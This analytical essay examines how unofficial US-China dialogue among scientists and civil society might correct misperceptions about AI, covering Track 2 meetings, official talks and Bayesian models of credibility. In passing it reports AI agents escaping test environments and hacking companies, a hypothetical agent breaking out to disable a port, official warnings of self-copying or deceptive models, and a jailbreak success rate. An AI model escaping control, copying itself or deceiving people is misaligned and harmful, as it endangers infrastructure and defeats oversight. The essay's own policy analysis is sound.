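# Unofficial dialogue among scientists and civil society as a way to reduce misperception between states over AI

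## What is unofficial dialogue, and what is misperception between states?

Unofficial dialogue is organised talk across borders among people who do not speak for their governments. Scientists, former diplomats, retired officers and think-tank researchers from rival states have held such meetings since the 1950s. At first they mainly discussed nuclear weapons, and since the late 2010s they have also discussed artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the evidence on dialogue about AI comes from meetings between Americans and Chinese.

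One meeting of this broad kind took place in Beijing on 12 November 2026, a week before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026), the Americans came from the political parties, business and the strategic community, and the Chinese came from government agencies, think tanks, universities and civil society organisations. The theme was the relationship as a whole. The Americans had not come as negotiators, but the next day Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and a member of its Politburo, received them and urged more dialogue on science, technology and AI. The two sides had by then held 15 rounds of these talks, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

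### Tracks, money and confidentiality

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and Track 2 talks involve only non-officials. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join non-officials but attend in a private capacity, and nothing they say binds their government.

The Beijing meeting comes closest to Track 1.5, but it is a poor fit. Liu Haixing, who heads the Communist Party's International Department, spoke there about respect and "win-win" cooperation in his party's standard language, and it is hard to see how he was acting in a private capacity. Xinhua's list includes Chinese government agencies but no American ones. This imbalance is common in US-China talks because the Chinese state is more involved in universities and institutes than the American state is. That involvement also complicates the term civil society, which here means organisations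 outside government and business, such as campaign groups, charities, professional bodies and independent think tanks. Many Chinese organisations meet that definition only in part, because they need a state body's approval to operate.

Track 2 meetings on AI draw people with some standing in their own countries. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* describes several of them: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in talks on military AI; Sarah Beran, a former White House official on China and incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that runs several dialogues; and Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who joined several AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Think tanks and universities usually organise the meetings. American funding comes mostly from private foundations, companies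 and individual donors, with an occasional government grant. The Chinese hosts are largely state-funded public universities and institutes, so the meetings are unofficial only to a degree.

Many meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it or which organisation the speaker belongs to. Some organisers also keep the list of participants, or the meeting itself, out of the press. Sacks told the American public radio network NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that people speak more candidly in these meetings and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), by contrast, has published an agreed text from its October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy. Outsiders can read such a text, but participants speak somewhat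 less frankly because each has to defend it at home.

Governments can use these meetings to test ideas without officially endorsing them. Beran says the Biden administration did so after China cut off military talks in 2022. Scott Kennedy, who runs a dialogue on economics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, values the meetings as a way to learn the other side's red lines and likely reactions. He also thinks they need some support from both governments to work, and some participants find the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors.

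### Misperception, and what resembles it

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, wrote the standard work on misperception between states, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He starts from the point that leaders act on what they believe about the world, but the results depend on how the world actually is. A misperception is a mistaken belief about what another state can do, what it intends, or how it sees one's own state. Jervis looked for recurring errors, such as leaders' tendency to see a rival's conduct as more centralised and deliberate than it is. Leaders also tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so when a rival arms itself, they see this as aggression even though the rival may be acting out of fear.

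AI creates many opportunities for the first of these errors. Suppose a private Chinese company configures an AI agent carelessly, and as a result the agent breaks into an American bank's network. If officials in Washington believed Beijing had ordered the break-in, they would hold a false belief about intent and might retaliate because of it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that one power could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

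Uncertainty differs from misperception because a government that knows it lacks information does not hold a false belief. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. An official who admits not knowing these things is uncertain, but one who feels sure that Beijing would report an accident at a Chinese laboratory, when Beijing has no intention of doing so, misperceives Beijing's intentions.

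In deliberate deception, somebody plants the false belief. American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of systematic distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model to copy its abilities cheaply. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reports that Beijing calls the accusation groundless. If the accusation is true and Chinese officials know it, their denial is a deception, and American scientists who came home persuaded by it would leave their government worse informed. If the accusation is false, Washington is the side with the misperception. It is also possible that the firms did it without the officials knowing. Calling a belief a misperception requires knowing the truth, and few outsiders know it in this dispute.

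States can understand each other correctly and still have conflicting interests. The United States limits the AI chips that China may buy. In November 2026, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says openly that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China wants the computing power and objects to the limits. Each government has understood the other correctly, so unofficial dialogue will not make their aims compatible, though it might stop either side from overestimating what the other wants.

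These categories are hard to separate in the security dilemma, where one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response then seems to confirm the first state's fears. The chip controls show how this can work. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing has accused Washington of following a Cold War playbook to hold back Chinese AI, and China is building its own line of chips. An American official can then take those chips as proof that China means to overtake the United States and that the controls were right. This can happen without either side being aggressive or even mistaken, since a cautious government may arm against a threat it cannot rule out. Misperception makes things worse when each side forgets how its own steps look to the other. Jervis added that some rivals really are aggressive and that reassuring them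 invites them to go further, so correcting a misperception may make a state more afraid.

### Official contact on AI, 2024 to 2026

Unofficial talks on AI have continued alongside limited and irregular official talks. The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. No second round followed for more than two years, partly because the delegations had come to discuss different things. Xiao (2026) noted the length of this gap with some surprise in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) conceded that sceptics of official dialogue, including former US officials, had reason for their doubts.

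Biden and Xi did manage one statement in between, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the statement in its published account of the meeting. Shanahan credits years of Track 2 talks with making the statement possible.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but not AI. Four days after Trump left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent spoke that month of starting within four to eight weeks and of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and by the summer China wanted technical rather than political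 talks, according to Quartz (2026). The two governments may also disagree about what they want from the whole relationship, because they both chose the phrase "strategic stability" to describe it but define the phrase differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

The talks began about four months later, on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, which helps explain why a finance minister and a trade negotiator led it. The American trade representative said export controls were not on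 the agenda for the AI discussion.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American announcement with the Chinese government's, which calls the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The difference is small and probably harmless, but the two governments used different names for a forum meant, as Bessent put it on 10 November, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should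 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Bessent, who was addressing the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but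 offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. A Chinese analyst reporting on American intentions that week would have found them hard to interpret.

Also on 20 November, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry wrote of human control in general and named no limits on military systems. Bessent himself described two different promises, first human involvement in "any military decisions" and then a bar on autonomy in "major military actions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi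 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. An oral agreement may lower the danger of war, but it may also create a new misperception if Washington believes Beijing made a promise that Beijing does not think it made.

The next chance to put it in writing is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's early December report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

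Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap between expertise and authority in both capitals, where the people who know how to test advanced models often have no power to decide and the people with power often cannot judge the tests. More meetings between presidents will not by themselves bring the right people together. Supporters of unofficial dialogue think it can help, since it lets experts from both countries compare what they know and take the result to officials who would not otherwise hear it. They claim that talks outside government can correct governments' false beliefs, which needs to be tested against the record. For that to happen, the participants have to learn something true about the other side, and a government that already believes the opposite has to take their word for it.

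## What do the United States and China misread about each other's AI?

Americans and Chinese suspect each other of racing to superintelligence at any cost, of not caring about safety, and of making safety proposals to hold the other side back. Each may also misjudge how good the other's systems are. Dialogue can correct the beliefs that are false, but some are largely true, and talks that removed a true belief would do harm. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the expected step before it, would do most mental work about as well as a capable person.

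### Racing for superintelligence

Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Washington's belief that the two countries are in a decisive race to AGI, that the winner gains a permanent advantage, and that the United States should therefore go as fast as it can while denying China chips. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Donald Trump's advisers are less united. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

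China's published plans are mostly about using AI. Its main national plan, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which summarises an article in Foreign Policy, the initiative sets a target of 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is not clear what the percentages measure. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has only a phrase about exploring paths to general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which any serious state-led attempt at AGI would require, according to Transformer. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) that the United States concentrates resources on the best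 models, while China treats AI as infrastructure for the whole economy.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued against the belief that the United States and China are racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, and that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close. Commercial interest helps explain why the story spread. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that China had begun its own Manhattan Project for AGI, and said his company would need billions of dollars in public funding to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch, as Transformer retells it. The belief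 could still be true, because commercial motives don't disprove it and public plans would not reveal a secret programme.

Some evidence points the other way, and part of it is newer than Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper. In September 2026 a top Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). State-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to an estimate in enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, although the same article reports that China's leaders put practical applications before AGI. In November the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist thinks self-improving AI is a very plain idea. The blogger's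 impression is that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

On the public record up to December 2026, China is determined to match the United States in AI, but Americans who think the Chinese state is pursuing superintelligence whatever the danger are wrong. The word "race" blurs these two claims. It is unclear what Chinese laboratories will aim for next, and American policy may influence their choice. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. The forecast was wrong, but such fears led Washington to speed up its own missile programme. A similar rush in AI could create a security dilemma by giving Beijing a reason to start the race that Washington fears.

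The Chinese belief that America is racing has firmer support. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there complained that it made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

### Caring about safety

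American policymakers hear that China has little intention of regulating AI and hardly discusses its risks, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements by influential people in the two countries. They searched in Chinese for the usual term for AGI, then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and gave priority to officials and to scholars likely to advise them. On the American side, they looked mainly at statements by policymakers and testimony to Congress.

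Prominent people in both countries have worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion would be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be cautious with any model that could deceive people or copy itself. A group of US senators wanted Congress to assess how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be.

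Wasil and Durgin chose the statements by hand, looking only for ones that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats. Their collection shows that influential people in both countries had these worries in 2024, but not how common the worries were. Wasil and Durgin described the Chinese scholars who feared for human survival as an influential minority.

Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger since then. In 2025 the cyberspace regulator wrote that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humanity for control, Mint reports. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that after an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on AI risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to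 jacquesthibs. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Chinese laboratories are further behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, reports that 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter restrictions on them, but it did not run the DeepSeek test. Shanghai AI Lab is one exception. It has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously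 Impossible AI Conversation* (2026).

The two sides disagree partly about what "safety" means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a Track 2 participant, reports that the Chinese side mostly meant existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, the filing of models with regulators, content control, and copyright in training data, while the Americans meant frontier models (the most capable ones), catastrophes, and loss of control. Think tanks in both countries have since published glossaries to clarify such terms.

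The Chinese committee that warned about deceptive models wrote both meanings into one standard. In it, the committee also lists content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system as a main security risk, and tells companies to suspend a user who enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, put regime security first among six AI risks, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). An American who reads such texts could understandably but mistakenly conclude that "AI safety" in Beijing is just censorship.

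Chinese experts, in turn, ask why the United States claims to lead on safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework for AI. Americans reply that California has a law on frontier models, SB 53, and that federal consumer-protection rules already apply to AI companies.

It is wrong to think that either country does not care about AI safety. But the evidence from 2025 and early 2026 fits the narrower American belief that most Chinese laboratories do less safety work than the leading American ones and publish less about it. The Chinese complaint was also correct in that the United States had no general federal AI law as of May 2026.

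### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments ran into these differences at their first meeting on AI. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs similarly reports that the American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side criticised American measures against China's AI industry.

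Some of the Americans complained privately afterwards that diplomats and general policy officials had dominated the Chinese delegation, and that there had been no serious discussion of frontier risks. Washington also rejected the idea of "chips for safety", under which it would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. A few months later, the United States hosted AI safety institutes from other countries in San Francisco and did not invite China.

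It made sense for China to send diplomats if it saw AI safety as part of a larger dispute over who may develop the technology. But the American delegation could easily see that choice as proof that China did not take the risks seriously.

Chinese accounts of the Geneva meeting are more favorable. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls it a cautious but meaningful step, because it made AI a regular subject between the two governments. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, credits the meeting with producing the nuclear statement of November 2024, though the Track 2 talks that Shanahan praised may have helped too. But the meeting did fail as a conversation about advanced AI, because only one delegation had come to discuss that subject.

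### The distance between the models

Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones were fairly similar in 2026. Geopolitechs collected several that spring. The US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, and the research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at roughly seven months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said six to twelve months.

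The size of the American lead also depends on the measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the top American models scored 79.2% and the top Chinese ones 78.8%. When people compared answers without knowing which model had written them, the American lead was small overall but much wider on expert-level tasks.

Many Americans still talk as if China were about to overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For example, China has spent enormous sums on its chip industry, yet Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

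Anthropic nonetheless considers a small American lead dangerous, partly because a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that electricity took decades to change armies and that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding may be relying too much on history. He grants that AI that speeds up its own development could spread faster than earlier technologies, but he gives this possibility only a paragraph.

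Each country may also underestimate the other's AI. Some engineers at China's top laboratories told reporters that an existential threat looks distant because the technology is still so immature. Qian, quoted by Mint, suggests that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. If so, Chinese officials who rely on their own engineers may underrate what American systems can already do. But at least one Chinese security analyst did not underrate Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws. After Anthropic announced it, he wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had an automatic Gatling gun.

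Among the models that companies have released, the United States leads China by several months, so it is wrong to think that China has already overtaken it or is many years behind. It is unclear how much a lead of that size matters. It is also unclear how strong the unreleased systems held by laboratories and militaries are because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles.

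### Safety proposals as a trap

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies temporarily stop developing the most advanced systems to allow time for thorough testing. The Chinese tabloid Global Times replied that the proposal had a "hidden agenda" against China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg. The suspicion had a basis in Amodei's writing. In a passage Qian quotes, he says that slowing down safely requires democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. His company has likewise argued in one paper for both tighter chip controls and safety talks with Chinese experts, on the grounds that such talks go best when America is far ahead.

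Some Chinese observers see this as part of a longer pattern in which the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure when the lead is overwhelming. Others told Geopolitechs that joint model testing could be used to spy on Chinese companies, or that Congress or a later president might undo any bargain. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States alone defines. But she supports exchanges on testing methods and incident reports if both sides take part equally, AI Safety in China reports.

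American sceptics suspect China of stalling. According to Kimmel, a former US diplomat, they argue that Beijing concedes very little in direct talks and that long negotiations delay changes it does not want. They also point to its record on earlier cyber and trade commitments. In 2015, for instance, the two governments agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last. Xi gave the sceptics further grounds for suspicion in July 2026, when he called for AI to stay under human control and then immediately objected to countries that overstretch national security, a criticism of the chip controls.

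Kimmel also asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the thirteen through his own contacts and referrals, so they are not a representative sample. But the former officials had negotiated with China, so a government would probably give their pessimism some weight.

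Both suspicions are partly true, because each government wants advantages from its safety proposals. They become errors when people conclude that advantage is the only motive. Amodei's pause would slow American companies, including his own, though by no more than their lead over China. Beijing's AI rules place a real burden on Chinese developers. Outsiders can't measure the mix of motives behind a proposal, but it helps to ask how much it would burden the side that made it.

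### An escaped agent

All these beliefs would matter if an AI system did serious damage across the border. Kimmel noted in September 2026 that AI agents had already escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills on a closed practice network. The agent finds a way out, treats the computers of a Chinese port as part of the exercise, and shuts down the cranes.

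If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese systems, Chinese investigators would find an intrusion that came from rented American servers, moved at machine speed and used flaws nobody had reported. An attack by an American intelligence agency could look the same, since the agency might use the same model. The agency might even stage an escape as cover. The company may not know that its agent has escaped.

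Some evidence would help tell a fault from an attack. A stray agent might also damage American systems or targets of no military value, whereas an attacker would probably choose the port for a reason and act during a political dispute. The company's logs would show the agent's instructions, but they would also reveal what the model can do and how the company tests it, so the company and Washington would hesitate to hand them over. Even if they did, Beijing would have to decide whether the logs were genuine.

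An early American warning would help, but how much would depend on what Chinese officials already believed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Washington would send a warning within a day after 80% of accidents and a false one after 20% of attacks. A Chinese official who first thought an attack 20% likely would lower that estimate to about 6% after a warning and raise it to 50% if none came. An official who saw American safety talk as a cover for containment might start at 80%. A warning would lower his estimate only to 50%, and the lack of one would raise it to 94%.

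The other beliefs could make an accident seem either more or less plausible to him. If he overrates American technology, he may assume the company has its agents under control, so an accident is unlikely. If he thinks Americans are racing regardless of the consequences, he may readily believe the company was careless.

The warning also has to reach the other side. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could fail in the same way.

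If the agent were Chinese and the damaged network were American, Washington would also ask whether the Chinese state had known about the flaws the agent used. China has rules that may require laboratories to report such flaws to the government. Anthropic assumes that the Communist Party would get first access to any Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's own. Ding sees some validity in this, but he cites a study that found the rules unclear about whom they cover and how serious a flaw must be before it has to be reported. American officials who read only the text of the rules could therefore conclude either that the state had known or that it had not. Chinese researchers who have dealt with the regulators would know more about how the rules work in practice.

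## How could a private conversation change what a government believes?

A Chinese researcher may know how the rules on reporting software flaws work in practice, while an American official has misread them. The two will probably never meet, but the researcher might attend a Track 2 meeting with an American professor who knows the official. Five things must then happen before the official's belief changes.

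The researcher has to know something true and relevant. He may know how regulators treat his own laboratory and wrongly assume they treat every laboratory the same way. He also has to be able to share what he knows without breaking a secrecy law or damaging his career, and the professor has to believe him. The professor or someone else then has to pass it on to the officials who deal with Chinese cyber incidents. Those officials have to accept it and act on it, for example by no longer assuming that Beijing knew of every flaw a stray Chinese agent used.

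A chain like this often fails even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose the researcher is right, and each of the four remaining steps succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. All four then succeed about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 17% if the researcher is also right only 70% of the time. Even perfect candour in the meeting would raise the 24% only to 34%. Nobody has measured the real rates, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show how an excellent meeting can leave policy unchanged.

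In practice the steps affect one another. The Chatham House Rule makes it easier for the researcher to speak, but it also stops the professor from telling the official who said it, and officials give less weight to an anonymous remark. If four steps each work 70% of the time, all four could succeed in anywhere from 0% to 70% of meetings, depending on how the failures overlap. The figure is 70% if the same meetings fail at every step, and 0% if every meeting fails at one or more steps.

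Repeating a dialogue helps if the failures are due to chance. Three independent tries, each with a 24% chance of success, give a 56% chance of at least one success, which is an argument for dialogues that meet every year. But if the researcher kept quiet because a law forbids him to talk, he will also keep quiet at later meetings.

### Why a denial changes so little

A government's decision to believe the other side can be modeled mathematically. A statement is cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice from the speaker and the listener cannot check it. Suppose a government thinks it 60% likely that its rival is racing, meaning building the most powerful AI as fast as it can whatever the danger. At a private meeting, the rival's experts say that their country is not racing.

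Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival is racing to develop AI, and the rival's experts deny it in private. How much the denial should change the government's mind depends on how often experts would deny it if their country were racing and how often if it were not. Suppose experts from a racing country would deny it 80% of the time, because they are loyal or afraid or have not been told. Experts from a country that is not racing would deny it 90% of the time, since a few would refuse to discuss the subject. Out of 100 such rivals, 60 would be racing, and experts from 48 of those would deny it. The other 40 would not be racing, and experts from 36 of those would deny it. Racing countries would account for 48 of the 84 denials, or 57%, so the denial should lower the government's estimate by three percentage points.

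Suppose instead that the experts bring evidence the listener can check, such as records of how a large computing centre used its chips, which outside engineers can compare with the electricity the centre drew. A country that is not racing could produce this evidence 90% of the time. A racing country could do so only 20% of the time, by forging the records or hiding the real work elsewhere. Out of 100 rivals, 12 racing countries and 36 others would produce it, so the government's estimate of the chance that its rival is racing falls to 12 in 48, or 25%.

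The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' rule, is easiest to write in odds:

odds of racing after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if racing ÷ chance of the evidence if not racing)

The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A denial multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, which lowers them to 1.33. If the speaker offers checkable evidence instead, the 1.5 is multiplied by 0.2/0.9 and falls to 0.33. The speaker's honesty affects the result only if the listener can tell an honest expert from a dishonest one, and at a meeting between rivals the listener often can't.

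More denials don't help much either. Ten independent denials would lower the estimate to 32%, a smaller drop than one piece of checkable evidence would produce. Ten experts who work under the same government and know its official line are far from independent, so the true effect would be smaller.

A country asked for checkable evidence risks looking more suspect if it doesn't provide it. In the example, 48 racing countries and 4 others fail to produce the records, so a government that is refused them should raise its estimate to 92%. But a country that isn't racing may have good reasons to refuse, because the records could also reveal trade secrets or military work. If such countries could hand over the records only 40% of the time, receiving them would lower the estimate to 43%, and not receiving them would raise it to only 67%. A government that treats every refusal as proof of racing ignores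 how often a country that isn't racing would refuse.

Some statements are believable even when lying carries no penalty. If a Chinese participant explains which office would answer an American call about an AI accident, he has little reason to lie, since both countries want the call to get through. Denials of hostile intentions are the hardest to believe, because a country with such intentions gains the most from lying about them.

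Scientists can therefore add most when the listener's own experts can repeat their work. If a Chinese laboratory shares a method for testing whether a model tries to copy itself, American researchers can run the test on their own models without having to trust anyone. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in the 1980s, when they set up seismic stations near nuclear test sites in both countries to show that a test ban could be verified. Scientists can also work out how a racing country would fake the evidence, and then design a test that is harder to fake. In the example, reducing the 20% to 10% would lower the final estimate from 25% to 14%. But a computer scientist has no special knowledge of what the Politburo or the White House intends, so her assurances on that subject are little more credible than anyone else's.

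### What governments want from experts

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) made a similar distinction in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal International Organization. He argued that governments turn to experts when they do not understand a problem well enough to know their own interests. They then need an explanation of how some physical or social process works and what is likely to happen if they act or fail to act, rather than raw data or guesses about other states' intentions.

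Haas called the groups that supply such accounts epistemic communities, meaning networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject that matters for policy. Members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a practical project to which they apply their knowledge. They need not be natural scientists or come from the same country.

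The shared standards separate such a community from a lobby. Haas wrote that its members would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. In his volume's case on whaling management, the whale biologists were an epistemic community, while the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners were not. A whole profession does not qualify either. Economists, for example, share methods but want different things, though a school such as the Keynesians might count.

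AI researchers in the United States and China only partly meet this definition. They use many of the same methods and benchmarks, so they share standards for much technical work. They disagree much more about causes, within each country as well as between them. Some expect AI to escape human control, and others think the idea far-fetched. The smaller group that works on loss of control comes closer to Haas's definition. But some of its members work for companies that would gain or lose from the policies they recommend, so a foreign listener may reasonably wonder whether they would withdraw from the debate if the evidence contradicted their views.

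Haas's theory offers unofficial dialogue a way around the problem of cheap talk. Suppose American officials think their country's interest lies in reaching superintelligence first. Experts then convince them that nobody in either country yet knows how to keep such a system under control. The officials may come to want safer laboratories in both countries because their view of the technology has changed, even though they think no better of Beijing.

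Haas thought experts were most likely to influence governments after a crisis or shock, when the usual procedures have broken down and leaders cannot tell which policy would serve them. Experts can then explain causes, show how one problem affects another, and narrow the options that leaders consider. Their influence lasts longer if they or their ideas get a permanent place in ministries and international bodies. On this view, a dialogue may look useless for years and then matter a great deal after an accident, because officials need an explanation and the participants have one ready. Organisers could use this argument to excuse any length of failure, so a reasonable test is whether officials called on the participants when something went wrong.

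Haas saw limits to experts' influence. Leaders may accept only the advice that helps them do what they already wanted. They may cite gaps in the science as a reason to wait, or blame the experts when a policy fails. When experts are divided, politics tends to settle the issue. Haas noted that earlier studies of American policy had found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived. The international distribution of power also limited what expert networks could achieve.

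He also warned that what an epistemic community agrees on is accepted belief and may not be true. This is a serious problem for efforts to reduce misperception, because a group of American and Chinese experts who trust each other and reason alike could replace two different errors with a shared one. Officials would find the shared error harder to spot because both sides had vouched for it.

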